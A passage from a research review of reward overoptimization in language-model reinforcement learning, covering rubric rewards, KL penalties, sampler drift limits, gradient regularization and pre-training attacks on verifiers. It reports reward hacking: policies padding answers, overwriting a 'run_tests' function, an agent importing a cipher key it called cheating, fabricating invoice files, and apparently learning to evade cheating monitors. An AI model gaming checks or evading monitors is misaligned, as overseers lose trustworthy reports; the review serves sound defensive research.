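| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics overwhelmingly reward the presence of content, and the policy had learned to supply it. The share of presence criteria that it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and for safety disclaimers alone from 25.6% to 60.4%. For criteria about avoiding faults, the share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the policy met more of the presence criteria on a given prompt, it also made more false claims, because it made more factual claims overall. The fraction of claims that were false showed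 no such link.

A better judge still helped. In both medicine and science, overall quality fell roughly twice as much or more when the weak judge supplied the reward.

The severity of this problem depends partly on how the panel was told to judge answers. The instructions for grading without a rubric listed conciseness and relevance among the five qualities, and told the models to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. Someone who wants thorough answers might rank them differently. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts. Among prompts where both ways of grading produced a winner, the panel preferred the original model by majority vote on 57% of HealthBench prompts and 82% of the team's own. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy per setting, and they describe the link between presence criteria and worse answers as a correlation that still needs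 a controlled test.

### Criteria that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such a test and attributes much of the reversal to adding up criteria in a weighted sum. Easy points can then make up for a missed critical criterion, like the dose in the bicarbonate example, so training gives the policy an incentive to collect the easy points and leave the hard ones.

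The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts for 300 steps, with three random seeds, and scored it in two ways. "Coverage" is the HealthBench score under the criteria written for each conversation, which is the figure most papers report. "Appropriateness" is scored on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. It measures whether the response gets the decision right for the particular user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

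Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one test case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text.

The incentive to name items without discussing them was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unjustified high-risk test did not lower it. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point, so only the gain from naming an item is clearly larger than the noise.

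Their remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort a checklist once, before training, into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A response receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car crash, 32 criteria became four groups, including recognizing an emergency and describing the tests to expect. The language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition that denies the response credit for that group whatever else it contains, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent.

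Grouping changes what a single criterion is worth. If the policy meets criteria independently, with probability $p_j$ for criterion $j$, then raising the chance of meeting criterion $i$ increases the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = W \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where $W$ is the group's share of the total weight and the product runs over the other criteria in the group. Take three criteria worth 10% of the reward each. In a sum, going from never meeting one of them to always meeting it adds 0.10, whatever happens to the others. In a group, it adds 0.243 if the policy already meets the other two 90% of the time each, and 0.003 if it meets them 10% of the time. Isolated fragments earn next to nothing, and the last missing piece earns a great deal.

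| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One grade for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the responses by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone did not cause the loss. In medicine, the much simpler method of showing the judge the whole checklist and asking for one grade did as well as ProRubric. That method was also the best variant for Gunjal and colleagues. ProRubric did better than it in science, where grouping the criteria in their original wording barely helped.

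None of these rewards brought the policy back to where it started. Points still add up across groups, and ProRubric's responses still averaged about 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model. Appropriateness also fell from the start of training, so stopping at its peak would have meant not training at all. In a repeated set of runs, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps with the weighted sum and reached 23.8 by step 300. With ProRubric, it was 50.3 at step 50 and 35.3 at the end.

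Missing criteria matter too, as Mahmoud and colleagues had argued. When the researchers added one criterion to every checklist, that the response stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping achieved. It reached 43.1 with both ProRubric and the added criterion. The added criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure, so the test favors the missing-criteria explanation, but the results suggest that each explanation accounts for part of the damage.

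Training on the weighted sum lowered scores on a common set of appropriateness criteria in three of the four domains tested, by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue. In writing, scores rose by 16.0 points, for reasons the researchers leave open.

The rubrics also did not harm appropriateness when training put less pressure on them. Ordinary fine-tuning on a published set of RubricHub responses, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric on HealthBench, although it lowered scores on two question-answering tests outside the rubrics. Picking the best of six responses puts far less pressure on a rubric than 300 steps of reinforcement learning do.

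### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric stays the same from step to step, so the policy has a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, tried changing that target during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they tested the policy on new prompts with new rubrics. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these tests, with the stronger model's grades serving as the gold score.

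Without any countermeasure, the medical gold score on the hard part of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell by about 3 points, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses rose to 72%. The science gold score on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, fell 21.5 points from its peak of 67.5%. By then GPT-4o-mini was giving the policy about 95% of the available weight on the science training prompts and 98% on the medical ones. Late responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science response reached the length limit.

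At every step, Rubric Dropout randomly leaves out a fraction $f$ of the criteria when it computes rewards, always keeping at least three. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO can still compare them. The method requires one line of code and no extra calls to the judge.

To see what it does, let $\delta_k$ be the amount by which a response beats its group's average on criterion $k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the response's total lead over the group has

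$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2$$

The factor $1-f$ is the same for every response, and GRPO's rescaling removes it. The noise that remains affects some responses more than others. Suppose one response leads its group by 1.0 on a single criterion and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. With $f = 0.5$, both have an average lead of 0.5. The first response's lead is always either 1.0 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second's usually stays close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Training should therefore make steadier progress towards broadly better responses than towards a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this only as intuition.

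The table gives the peak gold score and the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, and the policies reached similar training rewards with and without it, but scores fell more slowly after the peak. In science, the policies trained with dropout still lost 18.0 and 16.4 points from their peaks. The formula gives a reason to expect this, since dropout makes the reward for a shortcut less consistent without changing its average. Dropout also doesn't correct for a judge that is too generous on every criterion.

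The advantage persisted in runs of two full passes through the data. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left. A rival method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the policy's current responses, ended 1.2 points below ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy may be learning to game those same criteria.

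Many rubrics also contain redundant criteria. The rubric for a question about the age at which children tend to dislocate an elbow has 16 criteria, including three about the condition becoming rare after age five. Another criterion requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each, which encourages padding. If two criteria cover the same thing, dropping each with probability one half removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped whole groups, which gained a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

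The medical gains are less certain than the science gains. Nearly every figure comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues ran only one setting twice, a 4-billion-parameter model on medicine with half the criteria dropped, and its late gold scores were 23.1% and 26.2%. That 3.1-point difference between identical runs is larger than the benefit of dropout in the medical table. The gain of 6 to 7 points in science would be harder to attribute to chance.

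### A stopping signal from the policy itself

If the gold score peaks and then falls, a developer would like to stop at the peak, but marking every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt and have it write ten responses to each of 300 test questions. Then they compute how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

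$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it would with the rubric in its prompt. The rubric-guided responses make a good target because the untrained model already scored 0.75 with the panel when given the medical rubric, about twice the best score that training against the weak judge achieved without the rubric in the prompt. A policy moves towards those responses if it is learning to actually meet the criteria, and away from them if it is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

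In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked in mid-training and then fell. Its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's, but the training reward did not reflect this change. The gap was a useful stopping signal in the medical runs at three model sizes, although the benefit was small: stopping at its peak lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the training reward's peak.

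The gap is measured against what the rubric asks for, so it cannot reflect faults that the rubric omits. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, but the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model.

### With and without a KL penalty

These declines might simply reflect a lack of regularization, so it matters how strongly each team regularized the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and their policies still overoptimized. Wang and colleagues describe an objective with a KL penalty but do not give its strength. Yang and colleagues do not report a coefficient, which leaves open whether a penalty would have prevented the decline they measured.

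A KL coefficient of 0.01 restrains the policy only weakly when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the standard objective, a gain of 0.1 in reward offsets the penalty for 10 nats of drift. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the same gain offsets the penalty for 2.5 nats.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the most informative comparison. Its main runs used no penalty, and the researchers then repeated the medical training at three penalty strengths, again with three seeds each. The untrained model scored 54.1 on appropriateness and 26.6 on coverage.

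| $\beta$ | Weighted sum: appropriateness | Weighted sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

With the weighted sum, a penalty of 0.01 removed four fifths of the gain in coverage and hardly any of the damage. Responses stayed at about 12,000 characters. A penalty of 0.04 removed most of the damage and two thirds of the gain. The researchers conclude that the penalty helps only by stopping the policy from learning.

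ProRubric did better on the same measures. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the policy kept 3.9 points of added coverage and lost 6.1 points of appropriateness. With the weighted sum at its best penalty strength, the policy kept 1.8 points and lost 4.8. The better reward roughly doubled the gain in coverage for a similar loss of appropriateness, but it still needed the penalty to do so.

### Models grading models

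In all of these studies, the gold measure is itself one or more language models, and it could have errors that emerge as the policy changes. The teams address this in different ways.

Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift the whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the training judge's score rises. They acknowledge that the argument fails if the bias depends on the kind of response. For example, a gold judge that scores long lists too low would produce a falling curve for any policy that learned to write them.

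Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judge models from three companies and compared their verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per field. The judges scored around 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement that counts passes and failures equally, which is within the range human graders reach with each other on similar tasks. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on a similar measure against physicians' verdicts, and the average physician scored 0.65. But these checks used ordinary responses from existing models, and the worry is about the strange responses that long training produces.

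The objection only partly applies to Wang and colleagues, because they know exactly how much of the reward comes from the bias they planted. Two of them also graded responses sampled from 24 points in their training runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unbiased judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average.

The choice of gold judge can change the size of a result, or even its direction. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness in medicine by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but by 8.2 points when the judge was a model related to the training judge. Two judges that saw no rubric both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner and the other in 94%. In science they disagreed, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the untrained model in 1% of such pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. They differed on whether the trained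 policy's fuller answers were worth their length.

Several judges and physician-written criteria therefore support the finding that long rubric training harms medical answers, while the finding for science depends heavily on which judge scores the answers. None of the four teams asked people to compare a trained policy's answers with the original model's.

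## Is restraint on the optimizer still needed?

In medical rubric training, even the better of two rewards needed a KL penalty to keep most of the starting model's quality. Many developers who train on verifiable rewards have dropped the penalty, mostly citing speed and freedom to learn. Dropping it for those reasons doesn't show that their rewards are free of errors worth exploiting, or that restraint has become unnecessary for a large part of training. At least one team trained without the penalty on verifiers that it later judged to be mostly too weak.

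### Why developers dropped the KL penalty

According to Lambert, the first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target for the policy's drift, measured by KL, and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% after every update to keep the drift near that target. Later recipes used a small fixed $\beta$.

DAPO, an open recipe from early 2025, omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Ackermann and colleagues give much the same reason for its absence from other recipes of that year, including those for GLM-4.5 and the Olmo models. Lambert quotes the developers of GLM-5, who removed it in 2026 "to accelerate RL improvement". He also says that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and don't keep a reference policy. Leaving out both saves memory and time, because computing the penalty requires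 running a second copy of the model on every response.

With any reward, including a learned one, developers might drop the penalty to speed up training, save memory or allow more exploration. They presumably believe the reward will remain reliable without it, but they may not have tested that belief. The recipes are therefore weak evidence of how reliable verifiable rewards are.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a KL penalty while training small open models as terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a command line. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small penalty made the collapses less severe, but overall reward was lower than without it, so the final recipe sets $\beta$ to zero.

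The training reward itself collapsed in those runs, so they were not cases of overoptimization. Ivison and colleagues blame numerical problems, which got worse when a task took more than ten turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five. The penalty kept training stable, and they found other ways to do that.

Sound verifiers don't explain why they dropped the penalty either. For a later version of the work, they had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the 14,601 tasks they had generated. It judged that 76.4% had verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 10.9% leaked the answer or the tests in the starting files. It found only 7.7% free of problems. One language model made all these judgements, so the true shares may differ, but the team acted on them, repairing 12,440 tasks and discarding about a thousand.

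The weak verifiers did surprisingly little visible harm. Training on the original tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate set of terminal tasks, from 41.9% to 57.2%. Training on the repaired tasks raised it from 49.4% to 65.6%. The team changed its testing setup in between, so only the gains can be compared, and only roughly, but they are about the same size. Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites had a similar outcome. Both experiments trained for a few hundred steps, which may be too few for a policy to find general exploits.

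In a light check of the trained model's test runs, Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but imported the secret key from the cipher's own code, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the result anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the invoices it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the expected summary by hand. Both attempts scored zero. Nobody checked whether the untrained model did the same, so these cases don't show that training caused the behaviour.

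### Limits on drift from the sampler

Developers still restrain the optimizer, but mostly relative to the policy that generated the responses rather than the original reference policy. In large-scale training, some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the policy has often changed by the time a response is used in an update. Generation and training software also round numbers differently, so the same weights can give a token slightly different probabilities in each. These differences accumulate over twenty turns of tool use, and the model is then trained on responses that the current policy might not have written.

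The traditional safeguard in PPO and GRPO looks at a ratio. If $\mu$ is the policy that generated a token and $\pi$ is the policy being updated, then the update ignores further movement once $\pi/\mu$ leaves a narrow band, often from 0.8 to 1.2. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different test, which they call Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). Their method drops a token from the update when

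$$\hat A_t\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu} - 1\right) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad |\pi - \mu| > \delta$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is the token's advantage and $\delta$ is a threshold, 0.1 in the terminal-agent recipe. The first condition means the update would push the probability further in the direction it has already moved, and the second means it has already moved too far.

Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.1% to 0.3%. The ratio is 3, so the traditional ratio rule blocks any further increase, although hardly any probability has moved. If another token has fallen from 90% to 75%, the ratio is 0.83 and the rule lets it fall further. DPPO instead lets the first token keep rising and stops the second from falling further. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that rare tokens are often the exploratory ones, so the ratio rule holds back exploration while permitting large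 changes to common tokens. Qi and colleagues report that DPPO trains more efficiently and stably than GRPO. In the first version of their work, Ivison and colleagues also found that DPPO limited the extent of collapse.

GLM-5 uses a method called IcePop for the same purpose, and the Kimi recipes set a permitted interval for the logarithm of the ratio. Lambert groups them with DPPO because all three discard the gradient from tokens that have drifted too far.

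None of these methods limits how far the policy can eventually move from its starting point. They compare it with the policy that produced the latest responses, which is itself updated as training proceeds. If each round of sampling allowed a token's probability to shift by 0.1, the probability of an exploit's first token could rise from 1% to 99% in about ten rounds. A KL penalty would continue to apply to that change. DPPO and IcePop prevent erratic updates, but they do not stop a policy from steadily learning something that the verifier wrongly rewards.

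Reinforcement learning by itself also tends to keep a model near its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor* (2026), which Lambert summarizes, finds that among the policies that solve a new task, training on the policy's own responses tends to reach those with a low KL from the original, while ordinary fine-tuning on other people's examples does not. The KL measured on the new task also predicted how much of its earlier ability the model forgot, explaining 96% of the variation. The tendency to stay close helps explain why removing the KL penalty often does no obvious damage. Lambert plots one run without the penalty in which the reward climbed over about a million responses while the KL rose and then fluctuated.

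This tendency protects against an exploit only if honest solutions are closer to the starting model than the exploit is. When the starting model already cheats more often than it succeeds, the nearest policy with a high reward is one that cheats. A KL penalty has the same weakness, since it leaves existing exploits in place. Even an exploit that is very rare at the start may be close enough for training to reach, as happened in an experiment with a deliberately planted loophole.

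### Penalizing an exploit during training

Researchers gave Qwen3-4B 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. They told the model in the prompt that a function called "run_tests" would evaluate its solution, but not that a solution could replace this function by defining its own with the same name. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its responses, or about once every four steps at 256 responses per step.

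Every run learned the exploit within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models replaced the tests on 93% of new problems. Their solutions failed the real tests on 79% of the problems and were correct on the other 14%. Models trained with the loophole closed almost never replaced the tests.

The researchers then left the loophole open and used a monitor to look for cheating. They either subtracted a penalty from the reward of flagged responses or screened those responses out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating near 0% and screening kept it to 0.9%. Both also produced models that programmed better than those trained with the loophole closed. This surprised the researchers, and they could not explain it.

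Screening worked less well because it never discourages anything. Responses that replaced the tests but were also correct stayed in the update, so the policy replaced the tests more and more often. Screening also failed badly when a monitor flagged too many responses. As the number of usable responses in a batch shrank, the few cheating responses the monitor had missed made up most of what the policy learned from.

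Imperfect monitors gave erratic results. The researchers made one by flipping 10% of the perfect monitor's verdicts. With a penalty based on this monitor, one of three runs learned to cheat, which brought the average final cheating rate to 15%. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, was right only about 80% of the time, but a penalty based on it held cheating to 0% in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was right only about half the time during training but caught 85% to 95% of the cheats. The penalty based on its verdicts kept the policy from learning the exploit, but coding ability suffered because the judge also penalized many honest solutions. When the researchers used the same judge for screening, two of three runs learned to cheat.

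The run that failed with the 90% monitor shows how large a penalty has to be. A correct solution earned 3 points and proper formatting earned 0.5. The penalty was 3, so a cheat that the monitor caught was left with 0.5, the same as an honest failure. One that it missed earned 3.5. If the monitor catches a share $a$ of cheats and the penalty is $P$, then the average reward for cheating is

$$3.5 - aP$$

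At $a = 0.9$ and $P = 3$, this average is 0.8, so cheating earned more reward than trying and failing. The average falls below 0.5 only when $P$ is greater than $3/a$, which is 3.33 here. A penalty of 4 would have lowered it to −0.1, but a larger penalty also does more damage each time the monitor flags an honest solution.

In the runs where the policy learned to cheat despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one run, the responses grew much longer, and the monitor was less accurate on long responses. In another run, the policy wrote more comments that misdescribed its code. There were too few runs to be sure that the policies had learned to evade the monitors, but adding a monitor to the reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

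The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may pass the tests by any means, then removing that instruction. They hoped the model would associate cheating with the instruction. Some models cheated little once the instruction was gone, while others cheated almost as much as before. The instruction that reduced cheating the most also lowered coding ability the most.

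### Steering the policy towards flat peaks

The KL penalty restrains the policy in every direction equally, including directions in which it could improve. Ackermann and colleagues try to keep it away only from places where the reward is likely to be wrong. If $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\nabla J$ is its gradient, the list of how fast $J$ changes with each of the model's weights, then their method maximizes

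$$J - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The added term makes steep places costly, so training tends to settle where small changes to the model barely affect the reward.

A steep change in reward is a warning sign because true quality usually changes gradually. Suppose a judge gives a wrong answer 5 out of 5 when it ends with a certain bracket and 1 out of 5 without it. The bracket doesn't change what the answer means, so both versions deserve about the same score, and the judge must be wrong about at least one. A policy that relies on the bracket is at a sharp peak in the reward, where a slight change in its output would lose most of it.

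Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound. Take pairs of the policy's responses that lie within a small distance $d$ of each other, and let $p$ be the probability of drawing such a pair whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. If the true rewards of such a pair can differ by at most $m$, then the proxy's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(m)\big)^2\, p$$

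With $K = 2$, $m = 0.1$ and $p = 20\%$, the excess is at least 0.05, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. This lower bound is smaller when there are fewer sharp pairs.

Under the bound, a sharp peak implies an error, but a flat peak can be wrong too. A judge that gave high marks to almost any long list would create a broad, flat region of bad responses, and this method could steer the policy into it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they did not observe it. The link from flat peaks to similar scores also assumes that the policy chooses from a continuous range of actions, not words. In arithmetic, the true reward can be as sharp as any exploit, because 408 is the right answer to 17 × 24 and 409 is wrong.

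So the case for the method depends on experiments. The table compares it with a KL penalty when the reward comes from a learned model, a rule or a judge. The first column gives the share of everyday requests on which GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. GPT-4.1 Nano had also supplied the preferences for the reward model. The other columns give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rule rewards a correct answer and correct formatting. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, sees the correct answer and grades the response from 1 to 5.

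| Regularization | Learned reward, 3B policy | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 44.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped with the learned reward and the judge but not with the rule, where it lowered the smaller policy's score by almost 8 points. The larger policy lost nearly all its ability when trained against the judge without restraint. Policies got undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the gradient grew as this began. All the policies in the first column also used early stopping, so the KL penalty had a benefit that early stopping did not provide.

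Gradient regularization did best in every column, even with the rule-based reward, which graded answers reliably. Ackermann and colleagues found that without restraint, the smaller policy concentrated on the easy formatting reward and got fewer answers right. On a harder set of mathematics problems, an unrestrained policy improved for 250 steps, then got slightly worse on most questions except the easiest. It ended at 54.8%, compared with 57.6% with gradient regularization. They describe this as hacking a rule-based reward. It looks more like poor generalization, because the rule still rewarded correct answers and the policy gave fewer of them on new questions.

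The method adds little to training time. In one setup, it raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating responses took 7.4 seconds. But no policy in these experiments had more than 3 billion parameters, and most of the results for policies with 1.5 billion or more come from single runs.

Ackermann and colleagues also offer a new explanation for resetting the reference policy, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero every 400 steps. In theory, if training converges between resets, $i$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ have the same optimal policy as one round with $\beta/i$. R1-Zero's 26 rounds at 0.001 would then be equivalent to one round at about 0.00004, which is almost no penalty. Yet in their summarization experiments, a strong reward model preferred the summaries of a policy trained with resets to human-written ones 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a fixed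 penalty, and no weaker fixed penalty did as well as resets. They found that as the gradient shrank late in each round, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. Resets may therefore restrain the policy in a way that $\beta$ doesn't measure. Resets made no difference for the best-performing of the four models tested.

### Attacking the reward before training

A developer can also look for exploits before the policy learns them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many odd inputs to make it fail. Ray's version generates wrong answers of known kinds, such as a response that mentions the right number but concludes with another, and runs them through both the verifier under test and a stricter version of it. Any answer that the verifier under test accepts and the stricter one rejects is a candidate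 exploit.

Ray wrote faulty verifiers for mathematics, for structured commands to software tools, and for code. They accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers respectively. Fixing them one step at a time showed which repairs mattered:

| Mathematics verifier | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Accepts the first number in the response | 83.3% |
| Also requires a marked final answer | 23.3% |
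| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 23.3% |
| Also requires a close numerical match | 0% |

For code, checking the program's return value instead of its printed output cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. For tool commands, the most useful fix was checking the command's values as well as its field names.

The zeros are less impressive than they look because Ray chose both the faults and the attacks. The strict verifiers only had to withstand attacks that Ray had thought of. A test on existing software is more informative. Math-Verify, a widely used open-source matcher, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 contained the correct number somewhere in the text but had no proper final answer. A stricter matcher accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct answers, but it could interpret only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify.

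Ray used simple search programs instead of training a language model. The programs chose among fixed answer templates and received only the verifier's reward. In all 100 trials, they found an exploit in the faulty mathematics verifier within four queries. After several rounds of search against that verifier, the average reward was 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the answers. A language model can produce a far wider range of answers, so it may take longer to find an exploit, but it can also find kinds that the templates leave out.

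Rubrics need a more flexible attacker, because nobody can list in advance every way an essay or a medical answer can be bad. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to attack each rubric before training. The attacker tries to write a response that meets every criterion but fails the user. If the response earns full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

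One example is a question about the capital of France. The original rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that also places Paris in Asia earns full marks. The revised rubric checks for that error. The revisions do more than add criteria, since the average number per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one set of test questions.

Yang and colleagues first measured how often each kind of rubric gave the better of two responses a higher score. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question did so 70.1% of the time. The method from *Chasing the Tail*, which refines rubrics by comparing excellent responses, reached 74.0%, and the attacked and repaired rubrics reached 77.1%. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a bad response, the figure fell to 71.7%.

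They then trained three models with GRPO on 2,000 real user requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. For Qwen2.5-7B, rubrics built with the *Chasing the Tail* method produced a win rate of 40.0% on AlpacaEval, against 39.6% for the repaired rubrics. After a correction for length, the repaired rubrics were ahead, 33.6% to 31.9%, which suggests that they gave less credit for padding. Training with the repaired rubrics also raised the model's score on physician-written criteria not used in training from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 30.0 for the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics.

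These runs are too short to show that the repaired rubrics resist overoptimization. With 128 requests per batch and three passes through the data, each policy received fewer than 50 updates. In the longer rubric studies, quality often peaked after 200 steps or more. Yang and colleagues also kept a KL penalty of 0.001 in every run to stabilize training, so they did not test whether the better rubrics would make it unnecessary.

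### Which lever did more

The mathematics results of Ackermann and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because the rule and the judge graded the same questions. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the judge, the best restraint raised accuracy from 20.7% to 41.0%. Replacing the judge with the rule raised it to 52.1% without restraint, and doing both raised it to 56.2%. For the larger policy, restraint raised accuracy from 1.9% to 67.8%, the rule raised it to 72.9%, and both together raised it to 75.7%. The rule improved accuracy more than restraint did for both policies, but restraint recovered most of the larger policy's lost accuracy even with the judge still in place.

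When a program can do the grading, it makes sense to improve the program first. Closing the LeetCode loophole removed the cheating completely, as checking answers on renamed trains had done for the train puzzles. A KL penalty would have had to suppress an exploit that earned full reward on every problem, and on GSM8K such a penalty lowered accuracy without correcting any verifier error. These tasks still need restraint mostly for stability, and limits on drift from the sampler provide it while interfering less with learning than a KL penalty does. However, fixing the program depends on someone finding the loophole, and those limits offer almost no protection against one that nobody has noticed.

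Restraint made a much larger difference when a learned model supplied the reward and no program could replace it. It determined whether the 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved or collapsed, and it added 9 to 15 points for the 3-billion-parameter policy. Restraint can also partly substitute for a better reward. Ackermann and colleagues found that gradient regularization let a policy trained with a weaker judge match one trained with a stronger judge and no regularization. They also found that gradient regularization had the largest advantage over a KL penalty when the reward model was inaccurate.

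Rubric training needed both better rewards and regularization. Stronger judges, Rubric Dropout and ProRubric each reduced the damage, but the policy trained with ProRubric stayed close to the starting model's level of appropriateness only when training also included a KL penalty.

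## Which tasks still need a learned reward?

Whether a task needs a learned reward depends on whether a program can check the response. DeepSeek sorted its tasks this way before it trained R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), rules graded questions with a definite answer, while a learned reward model judged whether free-form answers matched a reference and scored requests with no right answer, such as creative writing. A program can also check constraints on a response's form, even when nobody could list the good responses.

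| What a check can use | Example | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| A final answer | What is 17 × 24? | Whether the reasoning is sound and the explanation useful |
| A constraint | Summarize this contract in exactly three sentences | Whether the summary is accurate |
| A reference text | Explain why a swollen calf after a flight needs attention | Good answers unlike the reference, and errors in parts the check doesn't compare |
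| Only judgement | Write to a colleague whose father has died | Tact, warmth and almost everything else that matters |

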